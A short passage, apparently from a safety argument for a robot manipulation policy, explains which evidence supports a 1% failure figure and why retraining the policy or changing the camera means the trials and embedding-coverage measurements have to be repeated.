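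Only the random trials support the 1% figure. The other evidence helps show that the radius separates familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones. This matters when the mix of scenes changes, for instance because a new customer keeps cups on the right. A missed gap may affect too few scenes to push the average above 1%, but the developer could not rely on the robot to stop in unfamiliar scenes of that kind.

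The argument also holds only for the policy and camera that were tested. If the developer retrains the policy, the 299 trials no longer apply, and any metric computed with the policy's own encoder changes too. A new camera can shift the embeddings enough to change which scenes count as covered, so the developer would have to repeat at least the measurements and the random trials before using the claim again.
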